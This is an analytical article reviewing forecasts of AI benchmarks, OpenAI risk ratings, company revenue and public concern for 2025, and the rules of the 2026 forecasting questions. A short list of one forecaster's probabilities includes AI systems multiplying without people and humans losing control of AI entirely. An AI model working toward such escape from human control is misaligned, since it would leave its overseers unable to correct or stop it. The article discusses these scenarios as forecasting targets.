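Two of the four questions had answers within about five weeks of the survey's close. OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for model autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, because it was better than earlier models at coding and research engineering. It still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, an ability required for a high rating. On February 25, 2025, OpenAI gave its first medium rating for cybersecurity to deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

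OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) shows how much these ratings depended on benchmarks. The cybersecurity rating came from "capture the flag" puzzles, the same kind of task as in Cybench. The tool's medium rating for autonomy rested in particular on its score on SWE-bench Verified, which another survey question already covered. Someone who expected high scores on those two benchmarks had good reason to answer yes here too. These questions are therefore poor evidence of whether people who can forecast benchmarks can also forecast real-world effects.

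Forecasts of 60% and 65% favored the correct outcomes but were not very confident. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Eight forecasters on Metaculus were more confident about cybersecurity, with a forecast of 85% on AI Digest's question page in February.

### OpenAI changes the scale

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework that all four questions relied on. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, high and critical. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because it had not used them in its safety work.

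OpenAI also changed which areas it tracks closely. A capability now qualifies only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas met these conditions: cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, which had been part of model autonomy. OpenAI moved the rest of model autonomy to a list of subjects for further research. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats there, saying that outsiders could not fully study them without classified information.

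Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion by setting rules for its models' behavior, restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and investigating misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said this was because the harms from persuasion don't fit its definition of severe, so the decision doesn't show how persuasive its models had become.

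The old persuasion rating had not worked well anyway. Two of the three tests that OpenAI used for deep research measured whether it could manipulate another AI model into donating money in a simulated game or saying a particular word. In February, OpenAI had said it was rethinking its approach, because real influence campaigns also depend on how people personalize and distribute messages and how often the audience sees them. None of the three tests could show whether a model was as persuasive as someone who changes a whole country's politics. Because the question was void, the 40% forecast could not be judged right or wrong.

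The change also makes the two early results harder to interpret. If OpenAI had not given its first medium ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy by May, it could no longer have given them, because the medium level was gone, and the organizers would probably have declared those questions void too. The two questions could therefore resolve as yes or void, but were unlikely to resolve as no. This makes the yes results on all three settled questions weaker evidence of rapidly growing danger than they seem.

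### How the CBRN question became a yes

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the CBRN question to be ambiguous as well, because OpenAI no longer rated that combination of threats. No model had reached the high level under the new definition either. OpenAI had found that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under the new framework, were below the high level in all three areas.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can research the web and operate a browser, on July 17, 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the launch as High capability in the biological and chemical domain. Epoch AI's table of final results lists the survey question as resolved "yes", and its commentary cites a later model, GPT-5.2, as one that seems to have met the standard.

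This decision was reasonable because the old and new definitions are similar. Under the 2023 framework, a model could be rated high for helping people with basic training create a threat. Under the 2025 version, it has to give people with a basic technical background more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. A model that meets the second standard very probably meets the first. Still, the question asked about a CBRN score on a scale that OpenAI had abandoned, so the organizers' earlier view that nobody could answer it is defensible on a strict reading.

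The evidence behind the rating is also weaker than a "yes" suggests. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the higher rating as a precaution because several small improvements had accumulated in models already close to the threshold. SecureBio, an outside group that tests AI models for biological risk, gave the agent ten questions that required thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

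OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could delay a partly trained person by months. Transformer similarly reports that OpenAI added protections for GPT-5's release because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The answer "yes" therefore shows that OpenAI was no longer confident that its models were safe in this respect, but it does not show that a novice could succeed.

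The 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49. Averaged over the three settled questions, the median forecasts score about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The organizers' decision to count the CBRN question is debatable, and if they had declared it void, the average would have been 0.14, clearly better than answering 50%.

Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found that many doubted AI could help develop truly new threats. It thinks they were right about that, but AI could also meet the definition by helping non-experts, which respondents did not expect either. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake in another study.

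Some respondents may also have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk. Epoch AI gives this little weight because the same incentive would have applied to all four areas. I think this overlooks that a high rating obliged OpenAI to tighten security and add safeguards before release, while a medium rating required almost nothing of it. The incentive to underreport was therefore stronger for CBRN and persuasion, the two areas where respondents gave the lower probabilities. It was reasonable to consider this incentive, but OpenAI ended up choosing the higher rating on incomplete evidence.

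Forecasters on Metaculus did no better. The platform's version of the question stood at 25% in February, and its *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* has shown a chance as low as 10%. The survey's respondents answered before the clearest warning came in late February, when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon.

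### Revenue

The median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, up from the $4.7 billion shown on the survey page. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The companies probably passed $16 billion by August. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* puts OpenAI at $13 billion that month, and The Information had already reported that Anthropic was above $4 billion.

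The organizers' estimate of xAI's share can't have affected the total much. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, xAI's annualized revenue was below $1 billion in late 2025, or about 3% of the total at most.

The forecasts may have been wrong because people overlooked the word "annualized" and forecast revenue for the whole year. Cotra misread the question this way, and at first she thought this explained her error, because her forecast of about $17 billion was very close to total revenue for 2025. She then realized that she must have multiplied the survey page's starting figure by the growth she expected. That figure was already annualized, so her answer was too, despite her misreading. Lifland made the same point about respondents in general.

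The written explanations also suggest that misreading was uncommon. Of the 33 that Epoch AI counted, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, which was the correct reading, and two clearly referred to revenue for the full year, which was not. The other 22 were too vague to tell.

The confusion could still have entered through another number on the page. The organizers mentioned that OpenAI projected $11.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025 and pointed out that its annualized figure in December would have to be higher. They did not say how much higher. If OpenAI's annualized revenue started the year at $5.5 billion and rose in a straight line, it would have to reach $17.7 billion by December for the year to total $11.6 billion:

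(5.5 + 17.7) / 2 = 11.6

OpenAI's projection therefore implied more revenue for OpenAI alone than the median respondent expected for all three companies combined. A respondent who took $11.6 billion as the December figure and added a few billion for Anthropic and xAI would have arrived at about $16 billion. Respondents' explanations are too vague to show how many did this.

A better-supported explanation is the outdated figure for OpenAI on the survey page. By the end of 2024, the company's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. How much this explains depends on what respondents would have done with the correct number:

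| Calculation | December 2025 forecast | Share of the $14.4 billion shortfall explained |
|---|---|---|
| Actual median forecast | $16.0 billion | – |
| $6.4 billion growing threefold | $19.2 billion | 22% |
| $6.4 billion growing 3.4-fold | $21.8 billion | 40% |

Epoch AI's calculation uses threefold growth, the top of the range of two to three times a year that many respondents mentioned in their explanations. But threefold growth from $4.7 billion gives only $14.1 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times, and the last row applies that to the corrected baseline. The outdated figure thus accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths of the miss. The rest arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was about 4.8-fold from the corrected baseline.

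Respondents could have seen some of this growth coming. The survey page gave OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, an increase of 2.25 times in eight months. December 2025 was another sixteen months away, or two more periods of the same length. Continuing at the same rate gives:

3.6 × 2.25 × 2.25 = $18.2 billion

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in the fifteen months to the end of 2024, from $100 million to a projected $1 billion. At that rate it would reach $6.3 billion a year later. The projections for the two companies add up to $24.5 billion and use only numbers that respondents could see. That total is still too low, but forecasting it would have removed almost 60% of the error.

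Forecasters had good reasons not to extrapolate so mechanically. Fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get bigger, and Epoch AI reports that people had thought it impossible to keep growing by more than 100% a year with revenue of several billion dollars. Companies also have an incentive to show investors optimistic projections. Anthropic's base case for 2025 was $2 billion in revenue, and its optimistic case was $4 billion. The Information wrote in mid-2025 that such projections might have sounded crazy six months earlier.

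Few people seem to have expected revenue to be as high as it was. Metaculus forecasters gave higher medians than the survey on all five benchmarks, but the optimism that followed o3 apparently did not extend to revenue, where their forecast was about the same as the survey's, at $16.3 billion from eight forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) shows a median of $18.2 billion from nine forecasters, with an upper quartile of only $26.2 billion.

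### Public concern

Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans what they think is the most important problem facing the country. People can name more than one, and Gallup sorts their answers into categories. Participants in the AI 2025 survey forecast what percentage of people would give answers in the category "advancement of computers/technology" at the end of 2025. That percentage had averaged 0.45% from March to December 2024, and 0.38% over the last four of those months. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%.

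This error is small in percentage points, but as a ratio it is larger than the revenue error. The forecast was 3.2 times the outcome, while actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast. A rise to 2% would also have been politically significant. Binksmith and colleagues point out that in April 2025 about 2% of Americans named crime, education or race relations, and about 1% named abortion, terrorism or taxes. The median respondent was in effect predicting that Americans would name technology as a problem about as often as crime.

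Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number, such as 1% or 2%, to indicate that concern would grow but remain rare. A few forecast more than 5%, some because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract a lot of attention. AI Futures Project reports that its own staff did well on this question compared with other respondents. Several of them expect very fast AI progress, so people can evidently expect fast progress without expecting the public to become alarmed soon.

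The Gallup question can't detect small changes. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.45% is four or five people and 0.625% is about six. Chance typically shifts a figure this low by about 0.2 percentage points, so one month's poll could not show whether concern had risen. Averaging over several months helps, but the result depends on which months are included. For example, three months at 0.5% and one at 1% would average 0.625%, and Cotra gives the figure for December 2025 alone as 1%. But the poll could easily have distinguished 0.6% from the forecast of 2%, which would be about 20 people in 1,000.

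The question also can't show how many people worry about AI. Someone may be very uneasy about it and still consider inflation the country's biggest problem. A worker who loses a job to AI may answer "unemployment", while a parent who is angry about smartphones might count toward the technology category. The question can detect AI becoming the main national issue for a noticeable share of the population, which did not happen in 2025.

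Cotra calls the measure awkward and would prefer to know how high people typically rank AI among other issues, but she doesn't know of a regular poll on this. She also cites polling by David Shor, a political data analyst, that measures whether people view AI favorably, which Gallup's figure doesn't. Optimism about AI exceeded pessimism by about 4.4 percentage points, and 24% of people were unsure.

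### How often the intervals contained the outcome

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each of the seven numerical forecasts, and between 35% and 40% of those who answered each question did so.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
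| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

When the intervals are pooled, about 81% contained the outcome for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern. The 81% makes the forecasts look better calibrated than they were on individual benchmarks, because it averages three questions on which the intervals were slightly too wide with two on which too many missed. With only seven outcomes, one different result could change these percentages considerably. Epoch AI may also have calculated the share for OSWorld before the organizers raised that benchmark's result.

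The respondents' 80% intervals show how much uncertainty they allowed for, which the medians do not. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the intervals missed the actual score, which fits the split between people who answered before o3 and those who answered after. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was 7 points too high, but most people's intervals included the actual score. The median revenue forecast was far below the actual $30.4 billion, but 58% of those who gave an interval included that figure. The other 42% gave intervals that almost certainly ended too low.

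### Did forecasters lack data?

Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate. This explanation fits the CBRN question well. Benchmark scores change every few months, but OpenAI's CBRN rating had only four possible levels, and respondents had no numerical data over time showing how close a model was to the next level. The explanation partly fits the Gallup question, where past figures were so close to zero that a trend would have been hard to see.

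A lack of past data explains the revenue error much less well. Respondents had four revenue figures for OpenAI, covering almost a year, and two for Anthropic, and extending those trends would have given a better forecast than theirs. FrontierMath had far less history, since it was less than two months old when o3 was announced, yet the median forecast for it was nearly perfect, though partly by luck.

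Cybench is also a problem for the explanation, because it is a benchmark with numerical scores and respondents still underestimated the result by 20 points. The Cybench and revenue questions were the two on which the fewest intervals contained the outcome. For both, the survey page gave an outdated starting figure, and respondents expected too little growth from there. The true starting value was 29% higher for Cybench and 36% higher for revenue. Better data would have helped with both questions, but mainly an up-to-date baseline, which the organizers could have supplied.

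Revenue also has no upper limit, unlike a benchmark score. A score of 55% can't double, which limits how far off a forecast can be even when the forecaster badly misjudges the pace of progress. Revenue can grow fivefold in a year, so forecasts of it can miss by much more, even if people understand both subjects equally well.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey results largely support him, with revenue as a possible exception. I think that exception is too important to dismiss, because revenue is the survey's most direct measure of whether customers find AI useful. Cotra's forecasts also went against Patel's pattern, because she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

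Forecasts of AI's real-world effects were too high on some questions and too low on others. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who expected more progress on one question tended to expect more on the others. But in 2025 the companies' revenue grew almost fivefold, while the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem averaged below 1%. Anyone who expected both to rise together would have been wrong about at least one of them.

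## The AI 2026 survey and its changed questions

AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a second survey for 2026, inviting people to forecast benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. It closed on January 25. AI Digest does not appear to have published the median forecasts by early December 2026. The closest substitutes are prices on Manifold, which turned several of the questions into prediction markets, and forecasts published by individuals such as Cotra. The questions resolve on December 31, so every outcome below is provisional.

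### The new list

The table compares the 2026 questions known from the announcement and Manifold's copies with the 2025 questions. The last column shows the range that contained the middle of the traders' probabilities at some point during 2026.

| Subject | 2025 question | 2026 question | Middle of market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | – | Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 170–175 |
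| Software | SWE-bench Verified score | Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 3.5–4 months |
| AI research | RE-Bench score | OpenAI-Proof Q&A score | 30–40% |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath score | FrontierMath Tier 4 score | 60–70% |
| Speed of work | – | Uplift from AI | – |
| Revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | AI company revenue | – |
| Public opinion | Share naming technology as the top national problem | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks | −20 to −10 points |

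These markets had 15 to 63 traders each and stayed open as news came in, so their prices can't show what survey respondents thought in January.

The organizers seem to have dropped Cybench, OSWorld and OpenAI's risk ratings. The only reason they give in their announcement for the choice of questions is that these cover the developments they think are most important to track. The 2025 results suggest more specific reasons. Scores on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified had passed 80%, which left little room for another year of progress, and OpenAI had abandoned the risk scale. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also recommended collecting data on more real-world indicators, and uplift is one of these.

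The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum scores on the old ones, so the index has no fixed ceiling. Epoch AI can also change the method or rescale the scores. If it does, Manifold's question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, Lifland, who again has the final say, may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

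OpenAI-Proof Q&A is OpenAI's test of whether models can solve research and engineering bottlenecks. According to Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, the question is ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no results in 2026. The survey thus still depends on one company continuing to report results, and it lost its persuasion question in 2025 because of this kind of dependence.

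FrontierMath Tier 4 is a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added in the summer of 2025. The best score that December was 18.8%. Under the rules in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the question switches to a new version if Epoch AI releases one of similar difficulty. Metaculus, however, annulled the Tier 4 part of its *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which asked about scores on four benchmarks before September 2026.

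The rules also explain how to check that an AI system costs no more than people would. Suppose a test has ten problems, which would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100 for humans to solve, and the AI system solves six. The organizers add up the cost of the six cheapest problems, which is $210. For each of the four unsolved problems, they add $60, the highest cost among those six, or $240 in total. The system may therefore spend up to $450 on the whole test. This budget allows for spending on problems the system failed to solve, but not as much as $100 on each.

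For public opinion, the survey now uses polls by YouGov, a polling company. The organizers take the percentage of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and subtract the percentage who think the opposite. The last result before the survey closed was −11 points. According to Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, the organizers also accept a question about whether AI's effect on society is positive or negative. This makes it more likely that some poll will qualify, but a change of a few points could then come from the difference in wording.

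### How the doubling-time question works

The software question asks how quickly METR's 50% time horizon is doubling. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gives the rule. Only "frontier" models count, meaning those that set a new record for time horizon when they were released. The organizers take the latest such model and all the others from the twelve months before its release. They plot the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fit a straight line by ordinary least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible:

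ln(time horizon) = *a* + *b* × days

doubling time in days = ln 2 / *b*

Steady doubling produces a straight line on such a plot, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would rise from about 4.8 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. This fivefold increase would require 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months.

This calculation uses only the first and last values, while the survey's rule uses every record in between. Three hypothetical years, each starting at 4.8 hours and ending at 24, show how much those records can matter.

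| Record time horizons, in hours | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| 4.8 at the start, 7.2 in month 3, 10.7 in month 6, 16.1 in month 9, 24 in month 12 | 5.2 months |
| 4.8 at the start, 5 in month 3, 23 in month 9, 24 in month 12 | 4.4 months |
| 4.8 at the start, 16 in month 2, 19 in month 6, 24 in month 12 | 6.4 months |

A respondent could predict the year-end horizon exactly and still be wrong about the doubling time by a month or more. But the rule makes the answer less sensitive to a single lucky or faulty measurement.

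Another consequence is that the twelve-month window ends with the last record rather than on December 31. One Manifold trader calculated that if METR published nothing after its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, the fit would cover seven models and give 3.7 months. The question would resolve at that value even if progress had stopped for the rest of the year.

### When the test changes or runs out of hard tasks

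If METR replaces its set of tasks, the question will use the new set, provided it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult at each length. METR issued a revised version, 1.1, and a trader pointed out that it raised the estimates for models from late 2025. A revision that multiplied every model's time horizon by the same amount would leave the doubling time unchanged, but an uneven revision would change it. For example, if the starting value in Cotra's forecast rose from 4.8 to 6 hours and the end value stayed at 24, the year would contain two doublings instead of 2.3, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.

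A shortage of hard tasks is a more serious problem. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, explains why the interval is so wide. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and for many of the long tasks METR has guessed the human time instead of measuring it. The model solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. With so few failures, a handful of results can change the estimate a lot.

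The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. The uncertainty about this one model was therefore larger than the 2.3 doublings Cotra had expected over the whole year. Averaging over several models reduces the uncertainty less than usual, because the same shortage of tasks affects the estimates for all the strongest models.

METR was working hard on new tasks, but Cotra thought her colleagues might struggle to produce enough to measure models through the end of the year. METR did keep publishing, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* mentions that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May. Manifold had a separate market on whether the time-horizon question would prove ambiguous.

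Even with a large supply of long tasks, time horizon might be a poor measure of an AI system's ability. Cotra points out that it is almost impossible to split a one-hour debugging job among several people, since each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and most projects that take years are collections of shorter jobs. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then complete projects of any length, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Its measured time horizon would rise sharply although its underlying ability had improved only a little.

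Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. The two times have been close for the tasks METR has used so far, but they could soon diverge.

AI Futures Project also came to trust time horizons less. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), its staff called uplift in coding their favorite basis for predicting when AI will automate the work, partly because nobody knows how long a time horizon automation would require.

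### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts on January 14. Each range runs from her 20th to her 80th percentile, so she gave it a 60% chance of containing the outcome.

| Quantity | Value when she forecast | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | – |
| Combined annualized revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion |
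| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1–7% |
| Optimism about AI minus pessimism | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

Most of the medians stay close to existing trends. The index had been growing by 15.5 points a year, and adding that to 154 gives 169.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Extending that trend gives somewhat under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because recent progress might have been faster.

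The revenue forecast contains a slip. Cotra described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, which was her best guess at the growth in 2025. But $110 billion is 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have given about $152 billion. Her figure therefore implies much slower growth than the rate she named, even though she had badly underestimated revenue in 2025.

She also gave probabilities for four extreme outcomes by the end of 2026:

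- 10% that AI research would be almost fully automated, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.
- 5% that an AI system would outperform the world's leading expert in every field, at similar cost and speed.
- 2.5% that AI systems and their machinery could survive and multiply without any people.
- 0.5% that people would lose control of AI systems so completely that even the US military could not regain it.

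The probabilities shrink partly because she thought the most likely route to the later outcomes began with automated research in the middle of the year, which left only a few months for everything else.

Cotra revised her time-horizon forecast within a few weeks. After METR published its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Going from 4.8 hours to 100 in a year requires 4.4 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. Other forecasters had told her that a 10% chance of automated research was a bit high, but she now thought it was about right.

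Traders' forecasts moved in the same direction. In February, traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the chance that the record would exceed 20 hours by the end of the year at 53%. By June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* considered this nearly certain.

Cotra had also named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance each and the other five about 20%. She reviewed them on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). From the first five, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and probably produced a passable visual novel. A coherent four-minute video seemed close, but she wasn't sure whether an AI agent could organize a child's birthday party. From the other five, she counted only mathematics research worth publishing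 in a top journal as done, and only "in spirit", because AI might have needed help to write the papers. She thought an AI-planned wedding was still far off.

She concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that it would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December 31. By mid-August, with four and a half months left, it had completed roughly three easier tasks and one harder one, so her forecasts were not far off overall. Progress surprised her mainly in mathematics. Two AI models did much of the checking for her. She noted that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

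### Counting OpenAI's revenue

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. On October 8, Axios put the figure at $50 billion in Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure counted sales through partners at full price, while the lower one counted only OpenAI's share of them. Investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, which counts partner sales at full price. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

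The choice of method changes OpenAI's total much more than Anthropic's. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that these sales made up half its revenue in 2025. Subtracting the partners' cut would therefore lower Anthropic's total by only about 8%. Switching OpenAI to the opposite method raises its total by 40%, or $20 billion. At a 16% commission, partners would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year to earn that much. If partner sales account for most of the gap, OpenAI's partners must keep a much larger share than 16%.

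Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July, and Reuters' sources expected it to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. The next table combines that projection with OpenAI's figures. It leaves out xAI, which added little to the 2025 total and has since become part of SpaceX.

| Counting method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
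| Partner sales in full for both | $70 billion | $100 billion | $170 billion |
| Partners' cut removed for both | $50 billion | $92 billion | $142 billion |

The highest and lowest totals differ by $28 billion, almost as much as the three companies' combined annualized revenue a year earlier. If a question were resolved using public reports, as the 2025 one was, the answer would have been $20 billion higher in late September than in mid-October. A rule specifying the counting method would prevent this.

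"Annualized" also has no fixed definition. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding its income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. The result can differ from Cotra's simple monthly calculation. Quarterly revenue would be a more reliable basis for future questions, and Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, will have to report it regularly.

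The most recent news about OpenAI is that its revenue growth has reportedly slowed. Forlini (2026) covers the slowdown for Fortune in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Landymore reports revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for.

The year's total is still far above what the companies had planned. Early in 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times and that Anthropic projected four times or less. OpenAI began the year at $20 billion and Anthropic at roughly $10 billion, so those plans implied a combined total of at most about $84 billion. Cotra's forecast of $110 billion was higher, but it will probably still be too low on any of the three methods.

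### Provisional values in early December

| Indicator | Latest value | Date of that value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | About 12 hours; traders nearly certain of more than 20 | February; June |
| Doubling time | 3.7 months, by a trader's calculation | February |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 161 | Summer |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 42%; traders nearly certain of at least 80% | Spring; June |
| Uplift in coding | About 2, by Kokotajlo's estimate | Summer |
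| Combined revenue | About $150 billion, if Anthropic reaches $100 billion | November, with a year-end projection |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | No clear rise | Summer |
| AI's benefits minus its drawbacks | −11 points | January |

Several of these values are months old and progress this year has been rapid, so the capability figures in particular are more likely to be too low than too high. AI Futures Project put the index's growth at 15 points a year. Another five months at that pace would take it from 161 to about 167, close to Cotra's 169. The organizers may also count models released in 2026 but first tested after the year ends, so some answers could still change in January.

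Public opinion is harder to place because polls differ on whether it is positive or negative overall. Shor's poll found slightly more optimism than pessimism, while YouGov found that more people saw drawbacks than benefits, a gap of about 15 points between the two results. Gallup's (2026) annual survey with Bentley University found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favorable toward AI after two years of improving attitudes. Attitudes toward AI are a separate measure from the share of people who call technology the country's biggest problem. AI Futures Project's staff say AI seems much more prominent in public life than it was a year ago, and they wonder whether they picked the wrong poll to measure that prominence.

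## A standing panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), an invited group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. It has surveyed the same group about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years, whereas AI Digest asks for volunteers once a year. On questions where the outcomes are becoming clear, panelists mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, but forecasts of small effects on jobs and economic growth have held up so far.

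### Who is on the panel

According to Murphy and colleagues, the Institute looked in four fields for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. For computer science, it listed highly cited authors of different ages and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. For economics, it looked for people who publish on AI and technology, attend AI conferences or belong to an existing panel of prominent US economists. Industry members helped build leading models or work for well-funded AI companies. Policy members come from research institutes such as Brookings and RAND.

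| Group | Members in the first three surveys |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry staff | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| AI policy researchers | 119 |
| Superforecasters | 60 |
| Members of the public | About 1,400 |

The Institute's lists grew to about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Others joined on the recommendation of someone already invited. Company staff were the hardest to recruit, and only 57 of 1,640 took part. The Institute gives the four fields equal weight so that the large policy group doesn't dominate. On a typical question, weighting the answers didn't change the experts' median.

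An expert's field also made little difference. The Institute compared the fields two at a time across its questions about AI progress, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not clearly more skeptical of AI, nor company staff clearly more enthusiastic, despite their reputations. However, only 20 panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference between those companies' staff and everyone else.

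Most of the public participants had already taken part in the Institute's longer studies, so they are probably more patient with surveys than the average American. The Institute weights their answers by characteristics such as age, income, education and political party. To check whether careless answers were distorting the results, it also split 832 of these participants into two halves by their accuracy on 24 earlier short-term questions. The more accurate half did not consistently expect more or less AI progress than the other half.

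As part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to help create LEAP (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

### What the panel forecasts

Each survey has five or six questions, usually on one theme. The first three covered general AI progress, science, and AI adoption. The fourth covered AI research and the companies doing it, and later ones covered robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics. Murphy and colleagues also planned to cover AI safety and harmful incidents.

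| Quantity | Starting figure | Experts' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| US electricity used by AI, 2030 | 1% | 7% | – |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| Adults using AI for companionship daily, 2030 | 6% | 15% | – |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | – | 25% | 15% |
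| Capacity of very large data centers, 2030 | 36 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts | 83 gigawatts |
| Value of top AI companies per employee, 2030 | $14.2 million | $20 million | – |

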